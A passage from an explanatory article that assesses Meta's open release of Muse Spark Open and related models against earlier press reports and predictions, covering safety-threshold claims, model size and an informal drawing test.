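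The result of the safety check depends on what "new" meant. For Glimmer, Meta compared the model with other open ones and reached a conclusion close to Axios' wording. For Muse Spark Open, it announced only that the model had met the framework's thresholds. A model can meet a threshold and still be more dangerous than any model people could already download, or fail it without adding any new danger. The October announcement therefore does not show whether Meta met the condition that Axios' sources described.

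Meta has also never confirmed which "pieces" the sources meant. The most likely candidates are the training code and data, which Meta had not released with Llama either. Nothing in the October announcement suggests that Meta removed a dangerous ability from the public weights, the kind of withholding that would have improved safety most.

The word "largest" was slightly inaccurate. Muse Wonder is larger than Muse Spark Open, but Muse Spark 1.3 has the same base model as Muse Spark Open and was still closed when Meta opened 1.2. Wang's phrase in October, "most advanced", describes Meta's choices better. Size and price may also be poor guides to ability. In November Meta offered Muse Ember, which costs a fortieth as much as Muse Wonder. Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, an informal test he gives to new models, and found the results about as good as Muse Wonder's. One drawing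 test is weak evidence, but it suggests that Meta would be unwise to decide what is safe to open by size alone.

Some predictions others made in April were less accurate. MediaPost thought Meta might begin with a few open-source versions, but Meta began with a closed model and released an open one four months later. M.G. Siegler expected the open models to be smaller. Glimmer was, but Muse Spark Open was as large as the hosted model that had replaced it as Meta's flagship.
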